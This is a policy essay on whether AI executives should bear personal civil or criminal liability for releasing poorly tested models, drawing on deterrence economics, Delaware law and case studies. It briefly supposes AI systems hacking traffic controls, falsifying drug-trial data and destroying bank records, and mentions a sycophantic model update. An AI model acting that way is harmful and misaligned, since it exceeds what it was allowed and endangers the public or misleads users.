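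OpenAI's main business, OpenAI Group PBC, is a Delaware company. A shareholder could argue that its board had no way of finding out whether a model had completed its tests, or that directors read warnings of inadequate testing and did nothing. Jan Leike gave the board something like such a warning when, according to Florida's complaint, he wrote that safety was "coming third" behind products and research. In 2023 a Delaware judge confirmed, in a case about McDonald's former head of personnel, that officers also owe a duty of oversight, which includes passing warnings upwards. An executive who told directors that a safety panel had approved features when it had not would be an obvious defendant.

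Yet these claims rarely succeed. The judge who first set out the duty, in the 1996 *Caremark* case, called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. The shareholder must show that directors acted in bad faith, meaning that they knew they were failing to do their job, so a bad or even negligent decision does not breach the duty. OpenAI has a written framework, an advisory group and a safety committee, so it would be hard to argue that its board made no attempt to set up an oversight system.

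The claim also belongs to the company, so shareholders must normally ask the board to sue, or show that the directors are too compromised to decide fairly, before they can sue on its behalf. The McDonald's case failed on this requirement within weeks of the ruling on officers. A shareholder must also usually have owned stock when the wrong occurred, which is a further obstacle at OpenAI. The company completed its conversion to its present form only in October 2025, so the duty applies more clearly to its later releases than to the launch of GPT-4o.

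Delaware judges are also more willing to punish directors for ignoring breaches of the law than for taking business risks. If no law requires a particular test, directors who accept a release without it can defend the decision as a business risk. A statute that required the test would make that defence much weaker, even if it did not mention personal liability. Any damages would still go to the company, and people harmed by the model would have to bring their own claims.

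## Why might a threat to the executive work where a threat to the company does not?

Advocates of personal liability think that AI executives have too little to lose under current law. Tsetis bases this view on his experience as co-founder of Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements. For almost a decade he was legally responsible if the products hurt anyone, and he writes that this kept him awake at night and that it was a good thing. He argues that personal liability makes a leader worry about risks that a testing checklist leaves out, so she pushes staff to look for them, makes sure that bad news reaches her early, and is willing to delay a product even when waiting costs money.

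Tsetis thinks AI executives can make billions from a release and lose nothing of their own if it goes wrong. That exaggerates a little, since Florida is already asking a court to make Altman pay. Companies treat fines as "just another line item" because the sums are small beside their revenue and valuations. Executives who misstate revenue to investors can already be personally liable, and Tsetis wants consequences for those who underfund the safety team, ignore its warnings or hide problems from regulators.

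Tsetis also has a financial interest because he invests in Anthropic and in xAI, Musk's AI company. He would lose money if liability held them back, and gain if it made customers trust them, as he says it did at Nutrafol. His evidence is his own memory of one company, and he cannot know how he would have behaved without the threat. A supplement maker probably also gives up much less by waiting two months than an AI company does when it is racing competitors.

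Baker's blunter case relies on the fear of prison. He sets aside human extinction and worries about more ordinary disasters. An AI system might hack a city's traffic controls and cause fatal crashes, falsify trial data so that regulators approve a dangerous drug, or destroy a bank's records and their backups. He thinks each disaster is extremely unlikely, but that one will probably happen fairly soon because so many are possible.

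Several U.S. senators have similarly argued that civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models would give AI companies more incentive to combat cyberattacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. That argument supports threatening companies, but to justify threatening executives as well, advocates need to explain why a company that expects to pay for a disaster would still test too little.

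### The expected penalty

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968). He argued that people break the law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from any other use of their time. The deterrent is the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. A 5% chance of a $1m fine has an expected cost of $50,000. An executive who cares only about the average outcome would risk it for a gain of $60,000, but not for $40,000.

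A government can deter people by catching more of them or by punishing them more harshly. Harsher punishment looks cheaper, because police and courts cost money, while a longer sentence costs nothing until someone serves it. At the extreme, a government would catch almost nobody and ruin the few it caught. Becker's practical objection was that judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very severe.

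Attitudes to risk also matter. Raising the chance of conviction by a tenth increases the expected penalty as much as raising the penalty by a tenth. But in Becker's model, people who dislike risk respond more to the larger penalty, and people who enjoy risk respond more to the higher chance of conviction. The founders of AI companies have shown little aversion to risk, which is only suggestive but gives some reason to doubt that a small chance of a severe punishment would deter them effectively.

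### Companies that cannot pay for the harm

Expected penalties may lead a company to take care, but a company can lose only what it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines defendants who are "judgment proof", meaning that they cannot pay what a court orders. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would cost $100,000 like one that would cost $30,000, because either would take everything they have. Shavell also imagines an electricity company with $100m in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars' worth of damage. The company may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on making it safe.

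Investors value some of the big AI developers at hundreds of billions of dollars, enough to cover the damage from most of the disasters Baker describes. But a pandemic started with a model's help could cost trillions, and the company's value would probably collapse just as the claims arrived, because it depends on future sales of AI. The company might also escape paying if nobody could prove that its model was responsible. In either case, it would expect to pay for only part of the harm, so it would have too little reason to test.

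### Employees whom the company cannot discipline

Even a company that pays for all the harm may not be able to make its staff careful. *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) gives the example of a worker who could cause a $500,000 accident. The chance of an accident is 4% if he is careless and 1% if he is careful, and being careful costs him $2,000 in effort. Care is worthwhile because that $2,000 of effort reduces the expected harm from $20,000 to $5,000.

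The company pays for accidents, so it wants the executive to be careful, but the most it can do to punish him afterwards is withhold about $32,000 in wages. Taking care lowers his chance of losing that money by three percentage points, which is worth about $970 to him. This is less than the $2,000 at which he values the effort, so he doesn't take care. If the state can also fine him $100,000, he stands to lose about $133,000 in total. Lowering the chance of that by three points is worth about $4,000 to him, so he takes care.

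The company benefits because it saves more on accidents than it has to add to the worker's pay to make up for the risk of a fine. Its total cost per worker falls from $50,000 to $38,000. Polinsky and Shavell would then reduce the company's own liability by the amount of the fine, which lowers the cost to $37,000. Without that reduction, the company would pay twice, once in damages and again in wages, and its product would cost too much.

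This may describe an engineer who skips part of a test to go home early, but it fits the chief executive in the Monday example less well, because she releases the model early for the good of the company. Mullin and Snyder (2005), in *Targeting Employees for Corporate Crime and Forbidding Their Indemnification*, study cases like hers, in which the owners gain from an offence and the employee commits it only because of how the owners pay her. They find that a penalty on the employee can still help, particularly when the company cannot pay a fine large enough to deter it.

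### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real company. The chief executive can order one more test, under these conditions:

- Delay costs the company D = $200m.
- Testing cuts the chance of a disaster by d = 1 percentage point, from 3% to 2%.
- After a disaster, the company expects to pay F = $5bn.
- The executive bears s = 1% of the company's gains and losses, mostly through her shares.

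The test saves the company 1% of $5bn, or $50m. This is less than the $200m cost of delay, so the company skips the test. The executive reaches the same conclusion about her own money, since testing would save her $500,000 and cost her $2m. Giving her more shares would not change her mind, because both figures would grow in proportion.

Suppose that whenever a disaster happens, a court imposes a personal penalty on her with probability r. Let P be the value she puts on avoiding the penalty, so that it can stand for prison as well as for a fine. She tests only if

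d(sF + rP) > sD

With these figures, rP must exceed $150m, so if r is 5%, P must exceed $3bn. Few people have $3bn to lose, and a legislature seems unlikely to set a fine that high for one person.

Now suppose the penalty is for skipping the test, and inspectors catch 10% of executives who skip it, whether or not there is a disaster. The executive gains $1.5m by skipping, so she will test if 10% of P is more than $1.5m, which means P need only be worth more than $15m to her.

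The required penalty falls so far because she now has much more control over whether she is punished. If the court punishes her after any disaster, testing barely lowers her chance of punishment, since a disaster is unlikely anyway and the test removes only a third of the risk. The table adds an intermediate rule, under which a court punishes her after a disaster only if she skipped the test.

| When the executive faces the penalty | Her chance of a penalty without the test | Her chance with the test | Penalty needed to make her test |
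|---|---|---|---|
| After a disaster, even if she tested | 0.15% | 0.10% | More than $3bn |
| After a disaster, if she skipped the test | 0.15% | 0 | More than $1bn |
| Whenever inspectors catch her skipping the test | 10% | 0 | More than $15m |

The intermediate rule is a simple negligence standard. It works better than punishing the executive after every disaster because she can avoid the penalty completely by testing. Polinsky and Shavell recommend negligence for employees partly for this reason, while keeping strict liability for companies. But even a perfect negligence rule applies only after a disaster. In this example, the necessary penalty is therefore more than 60 times as large as under the inspection rule, which suggests that what triggers liability can matter more than how severe the penalty is.

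An inspection rule also works better when an executive is optimistic about her model's safety. Suppose she thinks the test would reduce the danger by only a tenth of a point. To get her to run it, a penalty imposed after any disaster would have to be worth $39bn to her, but a penalty for skipping the test would only have to rise from $15m to $19.5m. This is a serious practical advantage, because executives who have decided to release a model presumably tend to think it is safe.

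Sometimes a company will run a test without any personal threat to its executives. If the test would reduce the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, it would save the company $500m, so the company would run it anyway. With these figures, the company tests whenever the reduction is more than 4 points. Personal liability therefore matters much more when a test addresses an unlikely disaster than when the danger is obvious.

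At the other extreme, some tests are not worth running. If the disaster would do only $5bn of damage, the company would already pay for all of it, and spending $200m on a test to save $50m would be a waste. The case for forcing the executive to test depends on the public losing much more than the company pays. If the disaster would do $50bn of damage, the test would save $500m on average, and she ought to run it. But the public would still lose if the law made her run a test that cost as much and reduced the danger by only a tenth of a percentage point. The value of an inspection rule therefore depends on which tests it requires.

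The 10% detection rate is also a high estimate for a country with no inspectors. If it were 1%, the penalty would have to be worth $150m.

### Why the chance of punishment is low

A 5% chance of punishment after a disaster is plausible because four things have to happen before an executive is punished. Someone must trace the harm to the model, a prosecutor or plaintiff must choose to pursue the executive as well as the company, the evidence must connect her to the decision, and a court must find against her. If each of these happened half the time, the overall chance would be about 6%. The plaintiffs in the lawsuits against Altman are still far from completing these steps.

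Polinsky and Shavell point out that employees may also expect to avoid blame inside the company, because they can hide what they did or because they worked in a team. Testing an AI model involves many teams. At OpenAI, a chief executive could point to the staff who wrote the reports and to the Safety Advisory Group.

Other industries have this problem too. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a systematic review, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) note that corporate offenders generally run a low risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm. Even a prosecution that looks strong can fail. In February 2005 federal prosecutors charged the chemical company W. R. Grace and seven current and former executives with knowingly endangering the residents of Libby, Montana, where the company had mined asbestos-contaminated ore. An Environmental Protection Agency official called it one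 of the most significant environmental indictments in American history. None of the seven was convicted, and in 2009 a jury acquitted the company and the three executives who remained on trial.

Four years also passed between the indictment and the verdict. An executive deciding whether to release a model may give little weight to a trial that might happen years later, when she may no longer work at the company.

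### Who pays a fine on an executive

A fine deters an executive only if she pays it herself, and American companies can often pay for her through indemnification. Under section 145 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a company can cover an officer's legal costs, settlements, judgments and fines in a case brought by outsiders, provided she acted in good faith and reasonably believed that she was serving the company's interests, or at least not opposing them. It can also pay her lawyers during the case if she promises to repay the money should she turn out not to qualify. An executive who cut a test short to beat a rival could easily claim that she meant to help the company.

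Indemnification would make the $15m penalty in the worked example almost useless as a deterrent. If the company reimbursed the executive, she would bear only 1% of the penalty through her shares, or $150,000. With a 10% chance of being caught, her expected cost would be $15,000, compared with the $1.5m she gains by skipping the test. The company would not test either, because its expected bill of $1.5m is far less than the $150m it saves.

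In a criminal case, Section 145 lets the company pay an executive's fine only if she had no reasonable cause to believe that her conduct was unlawful. That would be hard to show if she knew the law clearly required a test and skipped it anyway. When the legal duty is vaguer, this limit is weaker than it looks. Mullin and Snyder cite the legal scholar Christopher Stone, who noted that some federal crimes require little or no proof of intent, that a conviction does not by itself create a presumption of bad faith, and that the decision to pay may fall to a lawyer who also works for the company.

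Lawmakers could ban companies from paying executives' fines. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, reached several settlements that barred defendants from seeking reimbursement or insurance money for their fines. One SEC commissioner, Harvey Goldschmid, called this "a critically important policy change".

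Mullin and Snyder think it is usually a mistake to ban companies from paying their executives' fines. Courts sometimes punish honest people, so an honest company also needs to protect its executives, and in their model a ban hurts honest companies more than criminal ones. They make an exception when a ban can help prosecutors convict the company, because an executive whose company will pay her fine has little reason to help them in return for a smaller one. That help would be useful in AI cases, where the best evidence of who cut a test short is often inside the company.

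Their general conclusion is less convincing for AI disasters. It assumes that high enough fines can always deter the offence, and that the only difficulty is avoiding hurting innocent people. That isn't true if the harm could exceed everything the company and its executives own. However, a disaster that large might bankrupt the company, which then couldn't reimburse its executives. So reimbursement is a bigger problem for fines imposed before any harm, when the company still has money. The inspection rule in the worked example would probably need a ban on reimbursement to work.

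### Insurance and the AI exclusions

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers claims against individuals for their decisions in office. A 2002 survey cited by Mullin and Snyder found that 98% of American companies with more than 500 shareholders had it. Section 145 allows a company to buy this insurance even for losses the company could not legally reimburse, such as the settlement of a shareholder lawsuit brought on the company's behalf.

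Insurers do not normally cover deliberate crimes. But most defendants settle without admitting wrongdoing, and their insurance can then pay unless the settlement forbids it. An executive sued for careless testing would often be well protected.

The protection may be shrinking. According to AI CERTs, which sells AI training and certificates, insurers are drafting "absolute AI" exclusions for these policies, and brokers report clauses that exclude claims arising from developing or deploying AI. AI CERTs also cites a 2025 warning from the insurance broker Gallagher that some policies exclude both shareholder claims and regulatory matters related to algorithms. This evidence is thin, since it comes from a vendor and AI companies do not usually publish their insurance policies. A leading developer may well be able to negotiate better terms than an ordinary company.

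If the exclusions did spread to the leading developers, executives would stand to lose more even without a new law. But this would matter mainly when the company could not pay for them, for example because it was insolvent. In most other cases, the company would reimburse them.

Insurance can also encourage testing. In Shavell's model, an insurer that can observe how careful a customer is charges less for more care, which leads the customer to take the right amount. If the insurer can't observe the customer's care, insurance makes the customer less careful. An insurer could ask an AI company for its test results and the names of the people who approved the release, and charge more if the answers were unsatisfactory. Insurers that exclude AI from coverage altogether give up that influence. Such exclusions also suggest that insurers don't yet know how to tell good testing from bad.

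### Very rich executives

Elon Musk is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and several founders of other AI companies are billionaires. The state could take far more from them than from the executives Polinsky and Shavell had in mind in 1993. Polinsky and Shavell worried that the state could not take enough from an individual to deter a large harm, because they thought even chief executives were unlikely to be worth several million dollars, except perhaps at very large companies.

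An executive's wealth makes liability for damages a stronger threat but a fixed fine a weaker one. A victim's claim for billions in damages would threaten Musk more than an ordinary manager because he has more to lose. In Shavell's model, people facing liability for harm become more careful as their assets grow. But Florida's maximum penalty of $10,000 for each wilful violation would ruin most people if a court counted enough violations, while a billionaire could easily pay it.

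An executive's wealth also tends to come from shares in the company, so she gains more from an early release. In the worked example, the necessary penalty rises in proportion to her share of the gains. If she bore 10% of the company's gains and losses instead of 1%, the penalty for skipping the test would have to be worth $150m, and the penalty after any disaster $30bn. A flat fine would therefore deter a salaried head of testing much more than the founder who can overrule him. Legislators who wanted to use fines would need to tie them to the executive's pay or shareholding.

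Executives differ in how much equity they hold in their companies. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he had none in OpenAI. In the example, almost any penalty would deter an executive with no stake. But she might still want to be first to build a powerful AI system, for fame or because she distrusts her rivals, and the example leaves those motives out.

### Prison and bans from office

Nobody can serve an executive's prison sentence for her. Becker observes that the same sentence costs more to people who could earn more outside, and an AI executive could earn a great deal. Most people would pay far more than $15m, if they had it, to avoid a few years in prison. The threat of prison could therefore easily be enough to make the executive in the example run the test if inspectors caught 10% of those who skipped it. It is much less clear that a prison term would match the $3bn penalty needed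 under a rule that punished her only after a disaster.

An executive who faces a risk of prison will ask for higher pay to compensate, as Polinsky and Shavell assume she does with fines. But higher pay does not reduce the sentence, and if she gets it whether or not she tests the company's models, she still has a reason to avoid prison.

Economists usually treat prison as a last resort, because society has to pay for it and loses the prisoner's work. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) describe it as a possible second-best option when a person's limited assets, or legal caps on fines, leave fines too weak. For a billionaire, the caps are the more relevant problem. Polinsky and Shavell add that if courts could apply a negligence standard perfectly, everyone would take care and the state would never have to imprison anyone. But courts make mistakes, and Polinsky and Shavell accept that an employee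 who fears being wrongly found negligent may become too cautious or avoid useful work altogether, and that this weakens the case for penalties on employees. This makes their argument harder to apply to AI, where reasonable experts disagree about what adequate testing is.

A ban from office is a more moderate penalty that the company also cannot bear on the executive's behalf. She would keep her existing shares but lose her job, her influence over the company and any future awards. For a founder who has spent years trying to build advanced AI, that might hurt more than a large fine. Punishment could also be more likely, since a regulator usually needs less proof than a criminal court. But a ban would be hard to enforce if the founder controlled the votes. She could choose an obedient successor and continue to run the company informally, unless the ban also covered people who manage a company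 without holding office.

### Whether penalties deter corporate offenders

Becker's essay cites two early studies that compared U.S. states on seven serious crimes, including robbery and burglary. They found that a higher chance of conviction and a harsher punishment both reduced crime, and that the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. Later research on ordinary crime has found a similar pattern. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the evidence that the certainty of being caught deters crime was much more consistent than the evidence that harsher sentences do.

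An executive's decisions are probably more calculated than a burglar's, which should in theory make her easier to deter. But researchers have found it surprisingly hard to show that penalties deter corporate offending. Simpson and colleagues collected studies of laws, penalties and regulation aimed at companies and their managers, covering offences such as pollution, price-fixing and breaches of workplace safety. Of the 25 average effects they calculated, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant.

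The results for punishment were especially weak. In 11 comparisons of individuals at a single point in time, the average correlation between punitive sanctions and less offending was about 0.03, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.14. The results also showed no consistent deterrent effect on companies. More rigorous studies tended to find less deterrence, so the true effects may be even smaller than these averages.

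These results do not show that personal liability has no effect. Most of the averages were based on fewer than ten studies, and some of the research asked people what they would do in an imagined situation instead of recording what they did. The category of punitive sanctions was also broad, so the results do not isolate the effect of threatening a chief executive with prison. But they are a reason to doubt that prison deters as obviously as Baker assumes.

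The 2014 review by Simpson and colleagues found that combinations of measures did better, with small but significant effects on both individuals and companies (correlations of about 0.10 and 0.11). *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) analysed 80 results from 58 studies and again found that mixed approaches deterred both groups. Among single measures, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, had a significant effect on companies, and that effect was not consistent across types of study. The 2014 review had found its clearest regulatory effect among individuals, but from just four results, so it is uncertain whether inspections influence individuals or companies more.

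Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend consistent inspections that also help an industry understand what it should do, backed by other interventions. This fits the worked example fairly well, since the $15m penalty works only if somebody checks that the tests were done. Without inspectors, or staff willing to report a skipped test, the chance of being caught would fall from 10% to close to zero, and even a long prison sentence would give the executive little reason to wait.

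## Should the company answer, or the person at the top?

If inspectors checked whether AI companies had run the required tests, they could fine a company without penalising its chief executive. In the worked example, the company gains $150m by skipping the test. If inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing, a company fine above $1.5bn would get the test run, and a personal penalty equivalent to the executive losing just over $15m would work equally well. Many legal scholars would still penalise the company first.

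### The case for making the company pay

The simplest reason to hold the company liable is that victims need money. If an attack costs a hospital $500m, seizing the home of the AI company's chief executive would recover little of it. In *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998), the law professor Reinier Kraakman explains the standard argument for enterprise liability, which is that employees usually cannot pay for the harm they can cause. If they alone were liable, they would have too little reason to be careful, and their employer would have little reason to make them careful.

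A company that has to pay can do a lot to make its staff careful, and *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) describes several ways. The company can often identify and discipline a careless employee more cheaply than the state can. It can make it harder to cut corners, for instance by letting the testing team set the release date. It can also monitor its staff and report misconduct, and staff are more likely to believe its threats if ignoring misconduct would lose it money.

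Making the company pay should also influence its owners. Large enough penalties give shareholders a reason to tie the chief executive's bonus to completed tests, or to replace her. *Vicarious Liability for Managerial Myopia* describes an economic model in which fines on a company can optimally deter its manager from misreporting, because the shareholders decide how much equity to give the manager. But this depends on shareholders having control, which they may not have at an AI company whose founder holds most of the votes. Arlen and Kraakman accept that managers of publicly traded companies bear much of the burden of preventing wrongdoing but do not directly pay the company's penalties. They think such companies may also need incentives aimed at individuals.

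Company liability can discourage testing too. A company that looks for problems creates evidence that plaintiffs can use against it. Arlen and Kraakman would therefore set high penalties and reduce them for companies that monitor their staff, investigate and report what they find. A cooperative company would still owe a penalty equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection, or $4bn for $1bn of harm with a one-in-four chance of detection.

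This kind of leniency can backfire if penalties are already too low. In *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) analyse companies that still profit from wrongdoing after paying their fines. In one example, a company accepts a monitoring programme that raises the yearly chance of detection from 40% to 60%, in return for a 40% discount on its fine. Expected harm rises by about a fifth, because the discount makes wrongdoing more profitable. If the state requires the same programme without a discount, harm falls by more than a quarter. When they halve the original fine, the discount reduces harm, but the compulsory programme still works better.

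This is a reason to require tests by law instead of rewarding companies for running them. American prosecutors have been moving towards rewards. Admati and colleagues describe a 2026 policy in Manhattan under which a company that reports its own fraud can escape prosecution and fines, even if its senior leaders took part.

### Why fines on companies fall short

Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, supposedly complained that a corporation has "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". *No Soul to Damn*, by the legal scholar John Coffee (1981), takes its title from the remark and gives what is still the standard reply to people who would punish only the company.

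He starts with what he calls the deterrence trap. To deter a company worth $10m from a crime that would gain it $1m, with an 8% chance of conviction, the fine would have to be $12.5m, which the company cannot pay. Shavell later described the same limit for accidents, and the leading AI developers would reach it only in the worst disasters.

Coffee's second objection is that, even when the company can pay, a fine mostly hurts people who had no say in the offence. The company's shares and bonds lose value, workers may be laid off, and customers may pay higher prices. A ruinous fine on OpenAI would hurt the researchers who had asked for more testing, as well as the charitable foundation that owns part of the company.

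Judges know this, and Coffee thinks that is why they have been lenient. After a price-fixing conspiracy among electrical equipment makers in the 1950s, General Electric paid the largest fine, $437,500, less than 0.3% of its net profit for the year. A judge today might be just as reluctant to bankrupt an AI company whose models run in hospitals and government offices.

Coffee's solution was to make convicted companies pay in shares. A court would order the company to issue new shares to a fund for crime victims, with the number based on the share price before the indictment. The company would keep its cash, so its workers' jobs would be safer, but its existing shareholders would own less of it. This penalty would work well against AI developers, since most of their wealth is in their valuations. It would also reduce the value of executives' holdings. But after a catastrophe that destroyed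 the company's value, the new shares would be worth very little.

Fines can also fail because the person making the decision faces different risks from the company. Coffee imagines a manager who can meet his profit target only by breaking the law. If he breaks it, the company has a 40% chance of being convicted, a risk it would not want to take. But if he obeys it, he has a 50% chance of losing his job, so he may break the law anyway. A product lead at an AI company with a fixed launch date could be in the same position.

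Coffee concludes that prosecutors should pursue both the company and the individual. They can use the same evidence against both, and each has a reason to testify against the other. He admits that he deliberately exaggerates his description of corporate life. His view that most corporate crime happens in middle management does not fit AI releases well, because the chief executive often makes those decisions.

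### The problem of many hands

Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model gives dangerous advice in Portuguese. An engineer knows that the safety filter works well only in English, and a product lead has decided to launch the model in Brazil. The safety committee reads a report that averages the results over 40 languages, and the board sees a one-page summary. Each of them acts fairly reasonably on what they know, but the company still releases a dangerous model.

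When many people contribute to a decision, there may be nobody with both the knowledge and the power to prevent the harm. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. Enterprise liability largely avoids the problem because the victim can sue the company without working out which employee was at fault. Kraakman notes that a company can be liable even when several employees' actions add up to a wrong for which none of them is individually to blame.

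Supporters of personal liability can reply that the chief executive's authority to stop the release is enough to make her responsible. American law already accepts a similar principle for certain food and drug offences. The position is reasonable because, even if she did not know about the Portuguese results, she could have required a single report covering the test results, the filter's weaknesses and the launch plan. Letting her escape liability by not knowing would give her a reason not to ask for one.

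However, the argument goes too far if it makes her liable for every harmful release. OpenAI's board can also reverse a release decision, so its directors would be liable too, even those who had heard nothing about the model. And as the worked example showed, an executive has little to gain from testing if she would be punished after any disaster, however well she had tested.

An executive's authority is a better basis for duties she can definitely carry out. She can make sure that staff ran the required tests and that someone compiled the results and showed them to her, but she cannot guarantee that she will interpret them correctly.

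OpenAI has had cases on both sides of this line. Its leaders released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o despite their testers' doubts, so the number of staff involved does little to excuse them. But OpenAI's staff apparently did not know about the software flaw behind the Hugging Face break-in. It would be fairer to make the company pay for that than to blame Altman, unless someone had warned him that the test environment was unsafe.

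### Two security chiefs

Personal liability can also fall on the wrong person. Coffee warned that large companies can make scapegoats of middle managers, while senior managers express shock and keep demanding the same results. The cases of two security chiefs help test this warning, because their jobs resemble that of a head of safety at an AI company.

Joe Sullivan ran security at Uber in November 2016, when hackers told the company they had copied data on about 57 million passengers and drivers. Ten days earlier he had testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was investigating a previous breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for people who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. It kept the breach secret for a year. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC and concealing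 a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time, had known about the breach and discussed treating the payment as an ordinary reward. Prosecutors never charged him, and the judge who sentenced Sullivan questioned why. Uber avoided prosecution through an agreement that gave its new managers credit for disclosing the breach and required the company to help with the case against Sullivan. But the jury convicted Sullivan for his own part in a cover-up, not for protecting Uber's data badly, so he was not simply a scapegoat.

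The case of Tim Brown, who ran security at the software company SolarWinds, is more troubling. In 2020 it emerged that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in a SolarWinds update that up to 18,000 customers installed. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and Brown, alleging that they misled investors about its security while he and his colleagues discussed serious weaknesses internally. The SEC did not sue the chief executive. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

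In both cases, nobody who set the company's budget and priorities was held liable. One reason is that a false statement or a cover-up is much easier to prove than a decision to spend too little on security. Prosecutors also reward companies for identifying individuals. Admati and colleagues trace this policy to a 2015 Justice Department memo, which gave companies credit for cooperating only if they disclosed all the individual misconduct they knew of. The requirement covers misconduct at the top, but the executives who oversee the internal investigation may not examine their own conduct closely. Prosecutors in the Boeing 737 MAX case likewise charged only one individual, a technical pilot named Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him.

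An AI law that penalised "the person responsible for safety" would risk the same result. In the Monday example, that person is the head of safety, who asked for two more months and did not get them. Punishing her would not change the chief executive's decision. The law would have to apply to whoever has the final say over the release, whatever their title. The lawsuits against Altman show that plaintiffs can sue a chief executive, but not yet that they can win.

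### Safety improvements without personal liability

Some of the best evidence for relying on companies comes from workplace safety. In 2009 America's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a threshold of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. *Regulation by Shaming*, by the economist Matthew Johnson (2020), uses this threshold as a natural experiment to measure how the publicity affected other workplaces nearby. A factory with a penalty just above the threshold is probably much like one with a penalty just below it, but OSHA publicises only the first.

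After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within about three miles, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked. The effect was smaller farther away but extended up to 31 miles. Injuries also fell. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. A former head of the agency said company lawyers had told him their clients feared the press releases more than the fines.

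*Regulation by shaming* (2020), published by the American Economic Association, found the improvement only where unions were strong. Johnson attributes this to employers wanting to avoid costly reactions from their workers. AI researchers are rarely unionized, but they are scarce and can easily move to a rival, so bad publicity about testing might worry their employers. However, the factory workers were protecting themselves, while a badly tested model mostly endangers people outside the company. Publicity made inspections more effective but could not have replaced them, because each press release followed an inspection and a penalty.

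A second study was about mines. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners that file reports with the SEC to include their safety records in those reports, even though a government website already published the same information. Hans Christensen and three colleagues compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file. The rule reduced safety citations by about 11% per hour of inspection and injuries by 13%, according to Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. The rule also lowered productivity by 0.9%, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*

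Christensen and his colleagues think the rule worked because investors read financial reports and rarely visit the mine regulator's website. That explanation is disputed. *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* found that the stock market did not react when coal companies disclosed safety incidents, and usually did not react to accidents that killed one person. Managers may have improved safety because they expected a market reaction that did not happen, or the mines may have become safer for some other reason.

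Neither study compared pressure on companies with pressure on executives, so we can't tell from them which works better. They also measured violations and injuries that happen often enough to be counted. An AI company could respond well to publicity about missing test reports and still neglect a danger that nobody had thought to test for. But the studies show that companies can become safer without a new threat to anyone's savings or freedom, and at a fairly low cost.

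### When personal liability adds something

Arlen and Kraakman describe company liability and incentives aimed at managers as "partial substitutes", because both can get the company to use its resources to prevent wrongdoing. Personal liability adds little if the company can pay for the harm, victims can trace the harm to it, and its owners can control its managers. Kraakman argues that most personal liability for managers is a backstop for companies that lack the money to pay, since well-funded companies insure or reimburse their managers.

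Personal liability is more useful when one of those conditions fails. A possible disaster might cost more than the company is worth, a founder might control the votes, or the company might be close to collapse. Kraakman cites research arguing that company liability may do little to deter fraud by top managers trying to save their jobs at a company that is likely to fail anyway. An AI developer running out of money with one more model to sell could be in a similar position.

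But a company that still profits from the offence can easily offset the effect of a personal fine. In the worked example, the company could legally offer the executive a $2m bonus for releasing the model on schedule, without mentioning the test. The penalty needed to make her run the test would then rise from $15m to $35m, and the company would have spent $2m to protect a gain of $150m.

Admati and colleagues find this kind of adjustment throughout their model. In one example, a fine on the company would reduce the harm it causes from 9 units to 7.65 if the manager's pay stayed the same. But the owners raise the manager's share of the profits from 0.40% to 0.42% to restore the incentive to work hard, and the harm rises back to 8.17. They respond similarly when the state fines the manager instead, although a large enough fine still stops the misconduct.

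They add that fining both the company and the manager would generally deter more, but that changes in pay could make this no more effective than fining the company alone. Suppose inspectors could also fine the company $500m for skipping the test. It would still expect to gain $100m by skipping, so it would still offer the bonus. A fine above $1.5bn would remove its reason to offer the bonus, and the personal penalty would then help deter an executive who had her own reasons to release the model early.

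Tsetis argues that executives should be liable because companies treat fines as a routine expense. But if the fines are that small, companies can also treat compensating their executives for fines as a routine expense. It would be harder to compensate an executive for prison or a ban from office.

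## Has the threat of prosecution made food, mines and factories safer?

In the United States, food and drug executives face a more direct threat of prosecution than almost anyone else in business. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, they can be convicted over contaminated food or mislabelled medicine that they did not know about, and imprisoned for up to a year. If Congress extended the doctrine to AI, it could apply to an executive who never asked whether anyone had tested a model's safeguards.

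### Rats in the warehouse

The doctrine dates from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1943 decision in *United States v. Dotterweich*. A small company in Buffalo, New York, bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some of the drugs were mislabelled, and one shipment was adulterated. The jury could not agree on a verdict for the company but convicted its president, Joseph Dotterweich, although nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments.

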